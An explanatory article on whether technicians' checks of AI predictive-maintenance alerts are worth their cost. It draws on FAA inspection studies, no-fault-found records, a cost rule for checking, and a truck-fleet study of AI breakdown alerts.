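# Human verification of AI maintenance recommendations: does technician inspection restore trust or only add cost?

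## What does it mean for a technician to verify an AI maintenance recommendation?

Predictive maintenance uses data about equipment's condition to decide when to service it. *SurvCF(t)* (2026), a paper on explaining failure predictions, contrasts it with reactive and preventive maintenance. In reactive maintenance, a crew repairs a machine after it breaks, which is often unacceptable where a breakdown endangers people. In preventive maintenance, the crew services the machine at set intervals of time or use, and so discards parts that would have lasted longer. Predictive maintenance is meant to avoid both problems. Sensors or cameras collect data, and software, often a machine-learning model trained on past records, uses it to estimate the equipment's condition.

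The estimate is sometimes wrong, so many operators have a person check each alert before deciding on a repair. An alert is a system's message that a component is likely to fail or looks defective. Verification is the person's check, done by reviewing data, testing or physical inspection, and it can range from a glance at a chart to taking a machine apart.

### One alert from start to finish

The full path has eight stages: sensor data, model score, threshold, alert, desk review, physical inspection or test, repair decision and recorded result. Few operators use exactly these stages.

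In *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, Sindewald, Latini and Rice use the fan air modulating valve on the Boeing 737 MAX to illustrate how Boeing manages an alert from design to retirement. The valve controls the cooling air that keeps hot air from the engine below 390 degrees Fahrenheit, and its usual failure is a torn seal. Sensors measure air pressure, air temperature and the valve's position. A recorder on the aircraft stores the readings, typically one per second, and the airline transmits the file after landing. After a day or two of transmission and processing, software on the ground can detect signs that the seal is starting to tear, before the fault sets off the aircraft's maintenance light.

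A model reduces many readings to one score, such as the probability of failure within the next month. Somebody has to choose the threshold above which that score triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also produces more false alarms. Simpler systems have no model and compare a reading, such as vibration, directly with a limit.

The alert then goes to a person, who in many industries is an analyst at a screen. Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, interviewed analysts from two large process industries in northern Sweden and from an equipment supplier. The analysts write the alarm rules for each component, because the plants produce far more recordings than anyone could read. When an alarm comes in, the analyst studies the signal and, if a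 fault has developed far enough, writes a note and a work order. The software is good at detecting faults, but people still judge how severe a fault is, how long the part will last and what to do about it. According to Löwenmark and colleagues, analysts find fewer than 20% of alarms informative. Faulty cables and sensors cause many of the rest, and an analyst can often catch those without leaving the office.

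Other firms divide the work differently. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes a pump manufacturer whose data analysts review anomalies together with electricians and mechatronic engineers, since an odd pattern in the data means little until someone who knows pumps has interpreted it. He also describes the chassis division of a German car maker, with about 1,500 employees, where warnings went straight to the plant operator. The operator had to walk to the machine and inspect it each time. During the test phase many warnings had no real cause, and the inspections took so long that operators began to pool the warnings and pick out the urgent ones. (The account of the car plant rests on four interviews and company documents, so it shows how one site worked and not how common the arrangement is.)

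After the inspection, the operator decides whether and when to repair, which can mean negotiating a time slot and consulting specialists. What the operator found and did is then recorded. At the car plant, these records guided responses to later warnings and helped improve the software. If a warning had no basis, or a machine broke down without warning, the staff reconsidered the thresholds.

Such records often contain the entry "no fault found", which means that an inspected or removed part showed no defect. This does not prove that the alert was false, because the part may have an incipient fault, one at too early a stage for a technician to see or measure by hand.

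### What a technician can check

A fault alert concerns a component's state now or in the near future, and it gives the technician the most to check. The technician can read the raw data, test the sensor, take a measurement or open the housing.

An estimate of remaining useful life, which forecasts how much longer a component can run before it fails or needs maintenance, is harder to verify. A technician can measure today's wear and judge whether the forecast looks plausible, but no measurement today can confirm a date two months away. Waiting would settle the matter, but operators usually replace the part first, so its true remaining life stays unknown. These incomplete records, which statisticians call censored, also hamper the people who build the models. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) derives mathematically how much information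 is lost when wear speeds up towards the end, as in a bearing. Records that stop halfway through the bearing's life keep about 3% of the useful signal, so a developer would need 32 times as many of them to match complete records.

When an AI system flags a possible defect in an image, the reviewer can check the same image. Network Rail's *How cutting-edge track technology is reducing delays for passengers* describes cameras under British inspection trains that take an image every 0.8 millimetres, or 70,000 a second at 125 miles per hour. Software flags possible defects such as missing fasteners, an inspection team in Derby reviews them, and local track managers receive the confirmed ones. Human reviewers can also be wrong. *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025) re-examines a camera system's apparent false alarms and attributes most of them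 to faint but genuine defects that human inspectors had passed as good. This is the developers' own interpretation of the disputed images, but if it is right, a reviewer who rejects such an alert lets a defect through and makes the system look less accurate than it is.

The newest kind of AI maintenance recommendation is a set of repair steps drafted by a language model. In aviation, technicians can check these steps against the manufacturer's manual or other approved data, such as a service bulletin. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) explains that technicians must follow this material, but it also collects evidence that they often skip the manual because it is hard to navigate and schedules are tight. By one estimate it cites, technicians spend 20 to 40% of their time searching the manual.

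The technician also has to check that the recommended step fits what the machine is doing, not only that it appears in the manual. *DiagFlowBench* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models in 1,676 conversations, using 50 industrial troubleshooting flowcharts. Half the conversations included a remark that the flowchart did not cover, where the right response was to decline or ask for clarification. The models invented a step in response to 2 to 9% of these remarks, depending on the model, but in 16 to 67% of cases they gave a real step from the flowchart that did not fit the situation. A technician who only looked up the step would miss this second kind of error. The models tested included small and older ones, and stronger models may do better.

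### Who decides

Operators also differ in how much weight the technician's judgement carries.

In the strictest arrangement, the technician must confirm an alert before anyone acts on it. Some of Herrmann's interviewees imagined a full version, in which the software proposes the repair, time slot, staff and spare parts, and a supervisor approves each step. The plant operators doubted that it would work, because a supervisor responsible for a long row of workstations would lack the knowledge that comes from maintaining them every day. Herrmann adds that the work could become monotonous and the approval routine, which raises concerns about automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the term "trivial monitoring" for a set-up in which the person can stop the process but not otherwise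 influence it. Even a skilled technician is in that position if they can only press "approve" or "reject".

In a looser arrangement, the alert is advice. The technician may act on it, postpone it, ignore it, or repair something no alert flagged. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish two forms of this arrangement. In one, the machine does its part and a person finishes the job, while in the other the two go back and forth, with the person supplying new information.

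Finally, people and machines can inspect the same equipment independently. The pump manufacturer's analysts came close to this, because they did not assume that every anomaly was a real problem. In the workflow that Herrmann derives from their case, sensors and the operator both monitor the plant. Either an anomaly in the sensor data or the operator's own suspicion is enough to start an investigation, which uses both the software and a further on-site inspection.

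### Four rates

To compare these arrangements, we have to count errors, and there are several ways to do that. In a hypothetical example, a system assesses 1,000 bearings, 50 of which have a fault.

| | Faulty | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- The base rate is how often the fault occurs among all cases, flagged or not: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
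- The detection rate is the share of real faults that the system flagged: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of healthy cases that the system flagged: 60 of 950, or about 6%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real fault: 40 of 100, or 40%.

People easily confuse the false positive rate with precision. In this example, six alerts in ten are false even though the false positive rate is only 6%, because healthy bearings far outnumber faulty ones. Precision falls further as faults become rarer. If only 5 of the 1,000 bearings were faulty and the system's detection and false positive rates stayed the same, it would flag 4 of the faulty bearings along with about 63 healthy ones, and precision would be only 6%. Precision describes what technicians experience, because they see the alerts but not the healthy bearings that the system correctly left alone, which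 number 890 in the original example.

### The faults that nobody checks

If a technician inspects the 100 flagged bearings and makes no mistakes, they dismiss the 60 false alarms and confirm the 40 real faults, so every repair is justified. But the 10 faulty bearings that the system did not flag stay in service, because nobody inspects them.

Medical statisticians know this problem from tests performed in sequence. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, point out that when only patients with a positive first test receive a second one, a poor first test spoils the whole sequence, however good the second test is. The detection rates multiply:

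overall detection rate = system's detection rate × technician's detection rate among flagged faults

If the technician recognises 90% of the flagged faults, the overall detection rate is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. That leaves 14 faulty bearings in service: the 10 that the system missed and 4 that the technician wrongly cleared. Confirmation can lower the detection rate or leave it unchanged, but it cannot raise it. The same trade-off appears when the second stage is also software. In its survey of automated visual inspection, *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) reports that a second filter can cut false alarms substantially but may suppress genuine defects if it is too aggressive.

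Independent inspection can catch faults that the system misses. Suppose a technician examines all 1,000 bearings without seeing the alerts and finds 70% of the faults, and a bearing is treated as faulty if either the technician or the system flags it. If the technician's misses are unrelated to the system's, both miss only 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of the faults, which is 3 bearings. But this takes 1,000 inspections instead of 100, and the technician's false alarms add to the system's. A fault too faint for the sensor may also well be too faint for the technician, so the assumption that their misses are unrelated is a strong one, as Fanshawe and colleagues stress.

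An operator who wants to keep the confirmation step can lower the threshold so that more real faults reach the technician, but the technician then has more false alarms to clear.

An operator that inspects only flagged equipment can calculate precision from its own records but not the detection rate, because missed faults come to light only through a breakdown or some other inspection. Even precision takes effort to calculate. Sindewald and colleagues suggest that aircraft alert providers first look at how often customers accept an alert and complete the work, and calculate precision and detection rate only for the alerts that perform worst. Acceptance is much easier to count, but customers may accept an alert that is wrong.

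### What the check is for

An organisation may want verification to improve decisions, calibrate trust, or make someone accountable. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind when they require a person in an automated process, including correcting errors, carrying liability and slowing the process down. They note that not all of these roles are meant to make the system more accurate.

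A check improves decisions if it leads to fewer needless repairs and fewer missed faults, which one can test by comparing results with and without it. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system for detecting unemployment fraud that, according to an audit, was wrong in 93% of the cases it handled alone and 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap does not measure the effect of review precisely, but human review still left many errors in place.

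Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is. Too little trust leads technicians to ignore correct alerts, and too much leads them to act on false ones. A technician who inspects the 100 flagged bearings and finds 40 faults has learned that about 40% of alerts are correct, even if none of those inspections changed a decision. But the technician has learned nothing about the 10 faulty bearings the system missed, and so has no better idea of how far to trust it when it raises no alert.

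Accountability requires only a named person with the duty to decide, so it can exist even when that person's check improves nothing. It can also be unfair. Chiodo and colleagues cite the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when a faulty system fails. A technician who signs off alerts without time to inspect them is accountable in this sense.

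## How accurate is the technician's inspection, and when is it worth its cost?

In the bearing example, the technician recognised 90% of the flagged faults. Researchers testing real inspectors have often found lower rates. The most detailed evidence comes from aviation, where more than 80% of inspections on large aircraft were visual in the mid-1990s.

### What twelve inspectors found on a Boeing 737

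In early 1995, Sandia National Laboratories tested twelve inspectors from four airlines for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) gives the results of the study, which Floyd Spencer led. The inspectors had 4 to 15 years' experience of visual inspection. Each had two days in a hangar in Albuquerque to work through ten tasks with a torch, mirrors and magnifying glasses. Nine tasks were on a retired Boeing 737, and the tenth used metal panels in which the researchers knew the position and length of every crack.

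The panels imitated the overlapping joints of an aircraft's skin, with cracks growing out from beneath the rivet heads. Of the 117 cracks long enough to see, each inspector found between 22 and 77, with an average of 54 (46%). (One inspector marked cracked rivets instead of individual cracks, which lowered his count.) Each also marked between 2 and 40 of the 382 places without a crack. Inspectors who marked more places did not reliably find more cracks. One found 69 cracks with 2 false calls, and another found 73 with 40.

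Longer cracks were easier to find. For each inspector, the researchers fitted a "probability of detection" curve, which relates the chance of finding a crack to its length. Eleven of the twelve inspectors reached a 90% chance at lengths between 0.16 and 0.36 inches, but the twelfth reached it only at 0.91 inches. In an earlier experiment on the same panels, inspectors typically reached 90% at about 0.1 inches using eddy-current instruments, which detect cracks by how they disturb an electric current in the metal.

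The researchers then used video recordings to find out why inspectors missed cracks. An inspector has to notice something at a rivet and then decide whether it is a crack. On average, the eleven inspectors with usable recordings noticed only about half of the cracked rivets, but correctly judged about 84% of those they noticed. An alert that names a component spares the technician much of the search, so 84% may be a better guide to verification than 46%.

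In the recordings, inspectors who stopped to examine a sound rivet wrongly called it cracked about 36% of the time on average, with individual rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Their overall rate of false calls was only about 3% because they passed most sound rivets without a second look. A false alert makes the technician take that second look, so it may lead to more false calls. However, these figures are based on few rivets per inspector, and the inspectors stopped at rivets that looked suspicious, while not every part that a system flags will look suspicious.

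One task on the aircraft came closer to verifying an alert because the inspectors knew exactly which parts to examine. The FAA had ordered airlines to check the tie-clips, small fittings inside the top of the fuselage. The researchers had confirmed cracks in 24 of the 98 clips by eddy current testing. The eleven inspectors who did this task each found between 12 and 21 of the cracked clips, or 70% on average, and wrongly marked about 4% of the sound clips as cracked.

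Inspectors sometimes missed a crack even when the job card described it. Two of the job cards each described a typical crack in the area to be inspected, and the 737 had both. Ten of the twelve inspectors found one of them, but only five found the other, a long bulkhead crack with 2 to 3 inches visible behind a fixture. One of the five said that the drawing on the card had led him to it. The FAA report attributes the misses partly to the fact that some inspectors had glanced at their cards only to see which area to cover.

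Knowing where to look can also distract inspectors from other damage. Some said they often approached a known trouble spot in a "confirmatory mode", looking to confirm a flaw they expected. One was so intent on finding such a crack that he fetched a magnifying glass, and missed a plainly visible 1.5-inch crack three inches away. The researchers judged that knowing the trouble spots helped more than it harmed. But a technician confirming an alert may likewise overlook damage next to the flagged part.

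Inspectors who did well on the panels did not necessarily do well on the tie-clips, so an operator cannot assume that an inspector who is good at one task is good at another. Training made a modest difference in a second experiment, in which 24 maintenance workers examined some of the same panels. The 12 qualified inspectors found 53% of the cracked rivets, and the 12 mechanics and other workers found 44%, with similar rates of false calls.

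These results are three decades old, and the inspectors worked in front of cameras, without alerts. Many of the cracks were smaller than those that inspection schedules rely on people to find, so the results do not show that the aircraft of the time were unsafe. The results also concern metal, whereas newer aircraft contain composite laminates, where a flaw between layers is a different problem from a crack at a rivet. *A Quantitative Assessment of Advanced NDI Techniques for Detecting Flaws* (Roach and Rice, 2014) examines these laminates.

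### When the inspection finds nothing

On the test panels, cracks shorter than 0.05 inches lay almost entirely under the rivet head, where no inspector could see them. If a sensor detected such a crack, the alert would be correct, but the technician would still record "no fault found".

When a system flags a fault early, the operator has more time to plan a repair, but the technician has less to see. A technician who confirms 80% of well-developed faults may confirm far fewer if the system flags them a month earlier.

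The records then understate the system's precision. In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 flagged bearings are faulty. If the faults are so early that the technician recognises only half of them, and the technician also wrongly confirms 6 of the 60 false alerts, the records show 26 faults and a precision of 26%, when the true figure is 40%. A developer who tuned the system on these records could train it to suppress its earliest correct warnings.

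In this example, the technician has cleared 74 bearings, and 20 of them (27%) are faulty, compared with about 1% of the 900 bearings that the system never flagged. It therefore makes sense to measure a cleared bearing again soon.

Airline workshops have long recorded many removed parts as "no fault found". Hardeman reported figures that two airlines gave at an industry meeting in September 1995. At British Airways, workshops found no fault in 38% of the electronic units that crews had removed for apparent defects, which cost the airline £34 million a year. Thai Airways put its rate at more than 50%. These removals predate machine-learning alerts, so the figures measure how often workshops failed to confirm a suspected fault, not how accurate today's systems are.

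Many such removals do begin with a real fault. Khan, Phillips and colleagues use the label for cases where a crew removed a serviceable part and nobody found the root cause, so the fault may still be on the aircraft. Aviation Today's *Special Report Avoiding NFF* (2005) explains that mechanics under pressure to get an aircraft away on time may replace two units to be sure of fixing one fault. If one of the two was sound, the workshop records "no fault found" for half of the removed units, even though every fault report was correct. A manager at the equipment maker Honeywell told the magazine that removing extra parts costs an airline little compared with delaying an aircraft.

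The workshop test can also miss a fault. Aircraft IT MRO (2020) lists incomplete bench tests and the difficulty of recreating the conditions in which a part fails as reasons. It describes "rogue units", individual parts that show the same fault again soon after a crew refits them.

Sometimes the people doing the check lack information that the system had. CNA, an American research organisation, ran a two-month pilot on the US Navy's F/A-18 Super Hornet, which records fault data in flight. The squadron's crews relied heavily on these data, but the staff at the next level of repair had never had access to them. The pilot gave those staff the data so that they could look for the root cause of a fault as well as test the part.

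To measure its alerts' true precision, an operator therefore has to track what happens after the inspection. If a cleared part fails within the period that the alert covered, the operator should count the alert as correct. If the part runs well beyond that period, the alert was probably false. ARINC's *Guidelines for The Reduction of No Fault Found (NFF)* (2008), an aviation industry document, likewise treats no-fault-found results as something to investigate, and lists maintenance practices, training and documentation among the possible causes.

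### A rule for when to check

An operator who receives an alert can repair the item at once, ignore the alert, or have a technician check the item and repair it only if the technician confirms the fault. Which of these is cheapest depends on six quantities:

- p is the precision of the alerts.
- s is the share of real faults that the inspection confirms.
- t is the share of false alerts that the inspection clears.
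- V is the cost of one inspection.
- R is the cost of a repair.
- F is the cost of a failure, including the repair afterwards.

Assume that a repair always prevents the failure, and that a real fault always leads to failure if the operator ignores it or the technician dismisses it. The average cost per alert is then:

- repair every flagged item: R
- ignore every alert: pF
- check first: V + psR + (1 − p)(1 − t)R + p(1 − s)F

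When the operator checks first, it pays for every inspection (V), for repairing the real faults the technician confirms (psR), for needless repairs when the technician confirms a false alert, and for failures when the technician clears a real fault.

Subtracting the cost of checking from the cost of repairing everything shows that checking is cheaper when

V < (1 − p)tR − p(1 − s)(F − R)

Here (1 − p)tR is the money saved by avoiding needless repairs, and p(1 − s)(F − R) is the extra cost of real faults the technician wrongly clears.

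In the same way, checking is cheaper than ignoring the alerts when

V < ps(F − R) − (1 − p)(1 − t)R

This time the gain, ps(F − R), comes from failures the check prevents, and the loss comes from needless repairs after wrong confirmations. Checking is the cheapest choice only if V is below both limits.

### The rule with invented numbers

As an invented example, suppose a repair costs 1,000 and a failure costs 8,000, in any currency. The technician confirms 80% of real faults and correctly dismisses 90% of false alerts.

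| Precision | Checking beats repairing everything if V is under | Checking beats ignoring alerts if V is under | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 854 | 14 | Ignore, unless a check costs almost nothing |
| 12.5% | 613 | 613 | Check if V is under 613 |
| 15% | 555 | 755 | Check if V is under 555 |
| 40% | −20 | 2,180 | Repair at once |
| 80% | −940 | 4,460 | Repair at once |

At a precision of 15%, the check saves 765 per alert on needless repairs but loses 210 on faults the technician misses, so it is worth up to 555 per alert. If the faults are at an early stage and the technician confirms only half of them, the loss rises to 525 and the check is worth at most 240.

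At a precision of 80%, even a free inspection would lose money. Of every 100 alerts, the technician would clear 34, and 16 of those would be real faults, so an item that passed inspection would still have a 47% chance of failing. Leaving it in service would cost about 3,800 on average, compared with 1,000 for a repair, so the operator should repair it whatever the technician finds. The inspection is therefore not worth paying for, at least as a way of deciding whether to repair.

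At a precision of 2%, only 20 of every 1,000 alerts point to real faults. The technician would confirm 16 of these, along with 98 of the 980 false alerts. Repairing all 114 items would cost 114,000 and prevent failures that would have cost 128,000. The gain of 14,000, or 14 per alert, would barely cover the time the technician spends walking to the machine.

With these costs, checking is worth most at a precision of 12.5%, where repairing everything would cost the same as ignoring everything. If an inspection costs 200, checking is the cheapest choice for any precision between about 5% and 30%. The bearing flags have a precision of 40%, which is above that range, so at these costs the operator should repair all 100 flagged bearings without checking them.

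How much a check is worth also depends on who does the inspection. With the average rates from the tie-clip task and a precision of 15%, a check would be worth up to about 500. With individual inspectors' rates, that limit would range from 314 to 652.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule leaves out delay, but a fault can get worse while the item waits for a technician. If one in ten of the faults the technician would have confirmed leads to failure during the wait, checking costs an extra 84 per alert at a precision of 15%. For a fast-growing fault, the wait could cancel the whole benefit.

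Inspection can also damage equipment. A technician who opens a sealed housing may let in dirt or refit a part badly, and if precision is low, most of the equipment they open will be healthy. The operator can add the expected cost of this damage to V, but should then add a similar amount to R, because a needless repair also disturbs healthy equipment.

When technicians are scarce, their wages understate the cost of an inspection, because time spent on one alert is unavailable for other work. An operator with more alerts than technicians can handle should start with those where an inspection saves the most per hour. It may have to leave some alerts unchecked even though checking them would be worthwhile under the rule.

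The rule requires values for s and t, which the operator has to measure on flagged items because the technician's errors may be correlated with the system's. A sound part that the software wrongly flags may look odd to a person as well. The 737 inspectors misjudged 36% of the sound rivets they stopped to examine. If technicians wrongly confirmed false alerts at the same rate, t would be 0.64 instead of 0.9, and at a precision of 15% a check would be worth up to 334 instead of 555. The technician may also simply trust the alert, which would raise s and lower t.

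Finally, a fault that the technician dismisses does not always lead to failure, because the system may raise a new alert or a routine service may find the problem. Suppose half of the real faults left in service are found in time for an ordinary repair. The average cost of leaving a fault alone then falls from 8,000 to 4,500. At a precision of 15%, it becomes cheaper to ignore an alert than to repair the item without checking, and a check is worth at most 335.

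### Choosing between a person and a machine

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a method for a related choice, whether a person or an automated system should detect failures. The method selects the option with the higher expected value. This calculation requires the probability that each will miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and the probability of a failure before either has checked.

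Sheridan and Parasuraman's method applies before either the person or the machine has judged the case, so it starts from the base rate. The cost rule for checking starts from precision because the machine has already raised an alert.

For the 1,000 bearings, letting the system decide alone is the cheapest of three options. With the costs above, each needless repair wastes 1,000, and each missed fault costs 7,000 more than repairing it would have. If the operator repairs everything the system flags, it makes 60 needless repairs and misses 10 faults, for a total of 130,000. If a technician instead inspects all 1,000 bearings without the system, finds 70% of the faults and wrongly marks 4% of the healthy bearings, the errors cost 143,000, plus the cost of 1,000 inspections. If the technician checks only the 100 alerts, confirming 80% of the real faults (s = 0.8) and rejecting 90% of the false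 alarms (t = 0.9), the errors cost 132,000, plus the cost of 100 inspections.

If a failure costs 3,000 instead of 8,000, the errors cost 80,000 when the system decides alone and 42,000 when a technician checks its alerts, so the check is worth up to 380 per alert. Checking could therefore be worthwhile for a pump whose failure costs little but not for one whose failure costs more, even if the alerts are equally accurate.

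### Does a more accurate prediction lead to a better decision?

The cost rule weighs a missed fault differently from a needless repair, but common accuracy measures often weigh errors in both directions equally. Several recent papers examine what this means for forecasts of remaining useful life. *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (2023) proposed judging a forecasting method by the maintenance decisions it leads to, such as whether to replace a component now.

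*Toward Decision-Oriented Prognostics* (Xie, Abdin and Fang, 2025) gives a mathematical example in which less accurate forecasts can lead to cheaper maintenance decisions. A component will probably last about 20 more cycles, where a cycle might be one flight. Planned maintenance costs 10 and a failure costs 100. The operator also pays 1 for each cycle of useful life thrown away and 5 for each cycle of disruption after a failure. Two forecasts that were equally accurate by a standard statistical measure led to maintenance dates with different costs. Doubling the error of both forecasts from 1% to 2% made both decisions cheaper. This can happen because the operator chooses from a limited set of dates, so one error may leave the chosen date unchanged while an error of the same size elsewhere in the forecast moves it.

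Xie and colleagues therefore train the forecasting model on the cost of the decisions it leads to. On simulated aircraft engines, this reduced avoidable maintenance cost by up to 22% compared with training the model for accuracy and then planning maintenance from its forecasts.

An experiment by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Focused Predictive Maintenance*, shows that such a saving can come with more failures. They trained two versions of a model on 80 simulated engines and tested them on 20 others, with a failure costing five times as much as planned maintenance. The version trained on maintenance costs made slightly worse forecasts than the conventional one, with an average error of 7.78 cycles compared with 7.30. Its maintenance plans still cost 9.3% less, mainly because operators would discard 11.3 cycles of useful life on average instead of 20.9. But it allowed 12 failures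 in 2,020 test cases, compared with 5 for the conventional version. The cheaper plan is better only if the cost assigned to a failure is right, and that cost is hard to establish for an aircraft engine.

Maintenance planning can reduce both costs and failures. *End-to-end predict-and-optimize dynamic predictive maintenance planning integrating prognostics*, an April 2026 preprint by van Oosterom and Mitici, studies the batteries of small electric aircraft that take off vertically. Their model predicts the cost of replacing the battery on each possible day, without first estimating its remaining life. They report 24% fewer battery failures and 9.4% lower costs than with conventional planning, although their introduction puts the reduction in failures at 21%.

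None of these studies includes a technician who checks the forecast, but the same reasoning applies to inspectors. In the tie-clip task, one inspector found 21 of the 24 cracked clips and wrongly marked 12 sound ones as cracked, so he judged 85% of the clips correctly. Another found only 12 cracked clips but wrongly marked just one sound clip, so he judged 87% correctly. With the invented costs above and a precision of 15%, however, a check by the first inspector would be worth up to 581, and a check by the second only up to 314.

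## What happened when a truck fleet gave its technicians AI breakdown alerts?

*Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* (Harris and Yellen, 2024) studied a consumer goods manufacturer that delivers its products across the United States in its own trucks. In March 2020 the company bought an AI tool that predicts engine breakdowns and alerts technicians, who were free to ignore the alerts. Harris and Yellen compared repair decisions on about 700 of the company's heavy trucks before and after the purchase. They don't name the company, and they refer to the tool by a pseudonym, PredictFix.

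### The fleet and the tool

A typical technician at the company looks after 30 to 60 trucks. Each truck produces about 4,000 sensor measurements and 10 fault codes a day. A fault code is a message that the truck's computer generates by a fixed rule, for instance when a temperature is unusually high. A technician with 30 trucks receives about 300 codes a day, and the technicians say false alarms are extremely common.

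PredictFix uses the same measurements and codes. It raises an alert when it calculates a high risk that a component will fail in a way likely to stop the engine, such as a cracked cylinder head or a coolant leak. Technicians could already see all the data, so the tool summarized it but added no new information about the truck. The fleet's managers, not the software, sorted the types of alert into high and medium severity.

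The tool also has no data on repair costs, parts availability or workshop capacity, so technicians had to weigh these themselves.

Harris and Yellen studied the six months before the tool arrived and a later period from March 2021 to November 2022. They divided the records into truck-weeks, each covering one truck for one week, with 4,406 from the earlier period and 16,925 from the later one. They counted only repairs that a technician had chosen to make, not scheduled maintenance.

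### How many alerts were right

In the later period, a high-severity alert preceded 21.4% of breakdowns. The same kind of alert appeared in 2.3% of the truck-weeks without a breakdown. These figures are the detection rate and the false positive rate, and the precision follows from them once the base rate is known. About 1.7% of truck-weeks in the later period ended in a breakdown, so 10,000 truck-weeks would look roughly like this:

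| | Breakdown | No breakdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity alert | 37 | 226 | 263 |
| No high-severity alert | 136 | 9,601 | 9,737 |
| Total | 173 | 9,827 | 10,000 |

Only 37 of the 263 high-severity alerts (14%) came with a breakdown. Of the 173 breakdowns, 136 happened without a high-severity alert.

Even so, these alerts performed well given the available data. Harris and Yellen trained their own model on the same sensor data, and at an equally low false positive rate it would have caught only slightly more breakdowns. The medium-severity alerts fell much further short of that model, but were still better than chance.

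The true precision of the high-severity alerts is probably higher than 14%, because a repair can prevent the predicted breakdown and make a correct alert look false. Technicians made a repair in the same week as 36.6% of these alerts, or about 96 of the 263. If the repairs prevented every breakdown in those trucks, all 37 breakdowns came from the other 167 alerts. The precision would then be about 22%, assuming the repaired trucks had been as likely to break down as the others with alerts. It would be higher if technicians repaired the trucks in the worst condition.

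Counting by the week has a similar effect, because an alert counts as false if the truck breaks down two weeks later.

### What the technicians did

Harris and Yellen estimate that a high-severity alert from PredictFix raised the chance of a repair by 18 percentage points, a large effect given that the chance in an average week was 10.5%. For medium-severity alerts, the effect was about 5 points. Because a good technician might have spotted the same trouble without help, they trained a model to imitate PredictFix and used it to find the weeks before the tool was introduced when it would have raised a high-severity alert. In those weeks, the chance of a repair was 8.3 points higher than in the week before, compared with a rise of 26.3 points when the tool was in use.

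But the fleet as a whole did no better than before. Technicians repaired trucks in 10.8% of truck-weeks in the earlier period and 10.5% in the later one. Breakdowns went from 1.43% to about 1.74%. Neither change was statistically significant, and the margins of error are wide enough to include anything from a slight fall in breakdowns to a rise of about half.

Harris and Yellen suggest that worsening conditions between the two periods hid the tool's benefit. The later period fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, when parts were harder to get. The average repair cost $128 more in parts and labour, an increase of about 21%, and workshops had 12% more open jobs per truck. Technicians with better information but more expensive repairs might make about as many repairs as before. To measure the tool's value, the researchers therefore had to separate what technicians believed about the trucks from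 what repairs cost them.

### Separating beliefs from costs

They did this with a structural model, a set of equations that describes how a technician decides, which they fitted to the decisions in the records. At its core is one rule. The technician repairs the truck if

perceived risk of a breakdown > cost of a repair ÷ cost of a breakdown

If a repair costs $500 and a breakdown costs $5,000, the technician repairs any truck that seems to have more than a 10% chance of breaking down that week. The full model also includes the effect on later weeks, since a repair this week makes another repair the next week less likely to be needed.

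The records show whether a technician repaired a truck, but not why. A technician who leaves a truck alone may think it is sound, or may think it is faulty but have no room in the workshop. The model separates these explanations by comparing different kinds of cases.

Suppose two trucks have the same sensor readings, but one is at a quiet workshop and the other at a crowded one. They are equally likely to break down, so if technicians repair the first more often, the reason must be cost. Now suppose two trucks are at the same workshop in the same month but have different readings. If technicians repair one more often, they must think it is riskier, unless a difference in the price of the job explains the choice. Across thousands of truck-weeks, the first comparison gives an estimate of the costs and the second an estimate of technicians' beliefs about risk.

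This shows how technicians rank trucks by risk, but not the percentage risk they see in each truck. To estimate the percentages, Harris and Yellen assume that technicians are right about the average risk across all trucks and that they think some trucks carry no risk.

The comparison of the two workshops also assumes that technicians know nothing about a truck's risk beyond what is in the data. Harris and Yellen argue that this is reasonable because the trucks have so many sensors. But a technician who opens the bonnet may see a split hose, and a driver may mention a strange noise. If a technician inspected a truck after an alert, found nothing wrong and left it alone, the model would treat the repair as unusually expensive. The study therefore cannot measure what a physical inspection adds, because it assumes that an inspection adds nothing to the prediction.

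### Better predictions

Harris and Yellen estimated the technicians' beliefs separately for each period and then compared them with actual breakdowns. They measured accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a technician rated a randomly chosen truck-week that ended in a breakdown as riskier than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

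Without the tool, the technicians' AUC was 0.598, so they would have ranked about 60 of 100 such pairs correctly. With the tool, it was 0.704. The researchers' own model reached 0.778, which they consider roughly the best possible with these data. By this measure, the tool closed 59% of the gap between the technicians and the model.

The technicians' beliefs also became more consistent. Before the alerts, they rated equally risky trucks very differently. The estimated size of this random variation then fell by almost 90%.

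Some of the improvement may come from the method. The estimate of technicians' earlier beliefs uses about a quarter as many truck-weeks as the estimate of their later ones, so it is noisier. That noise would make technicians look worse at predicting breakdowns in the earlier period than they really were, which would exaggerate the tool's effect.

### Where the savings came from

The researchers estimated the tool's value by simulating 500,000 years of truck operation under each of three assumptions: that technicians had their beliefs from before the tool, that they had their beliefs from after it, and that they knew each truck's true risk. They kept repair costs at their earlier level in all three simulations so that the pandemic could not affect the comparison.

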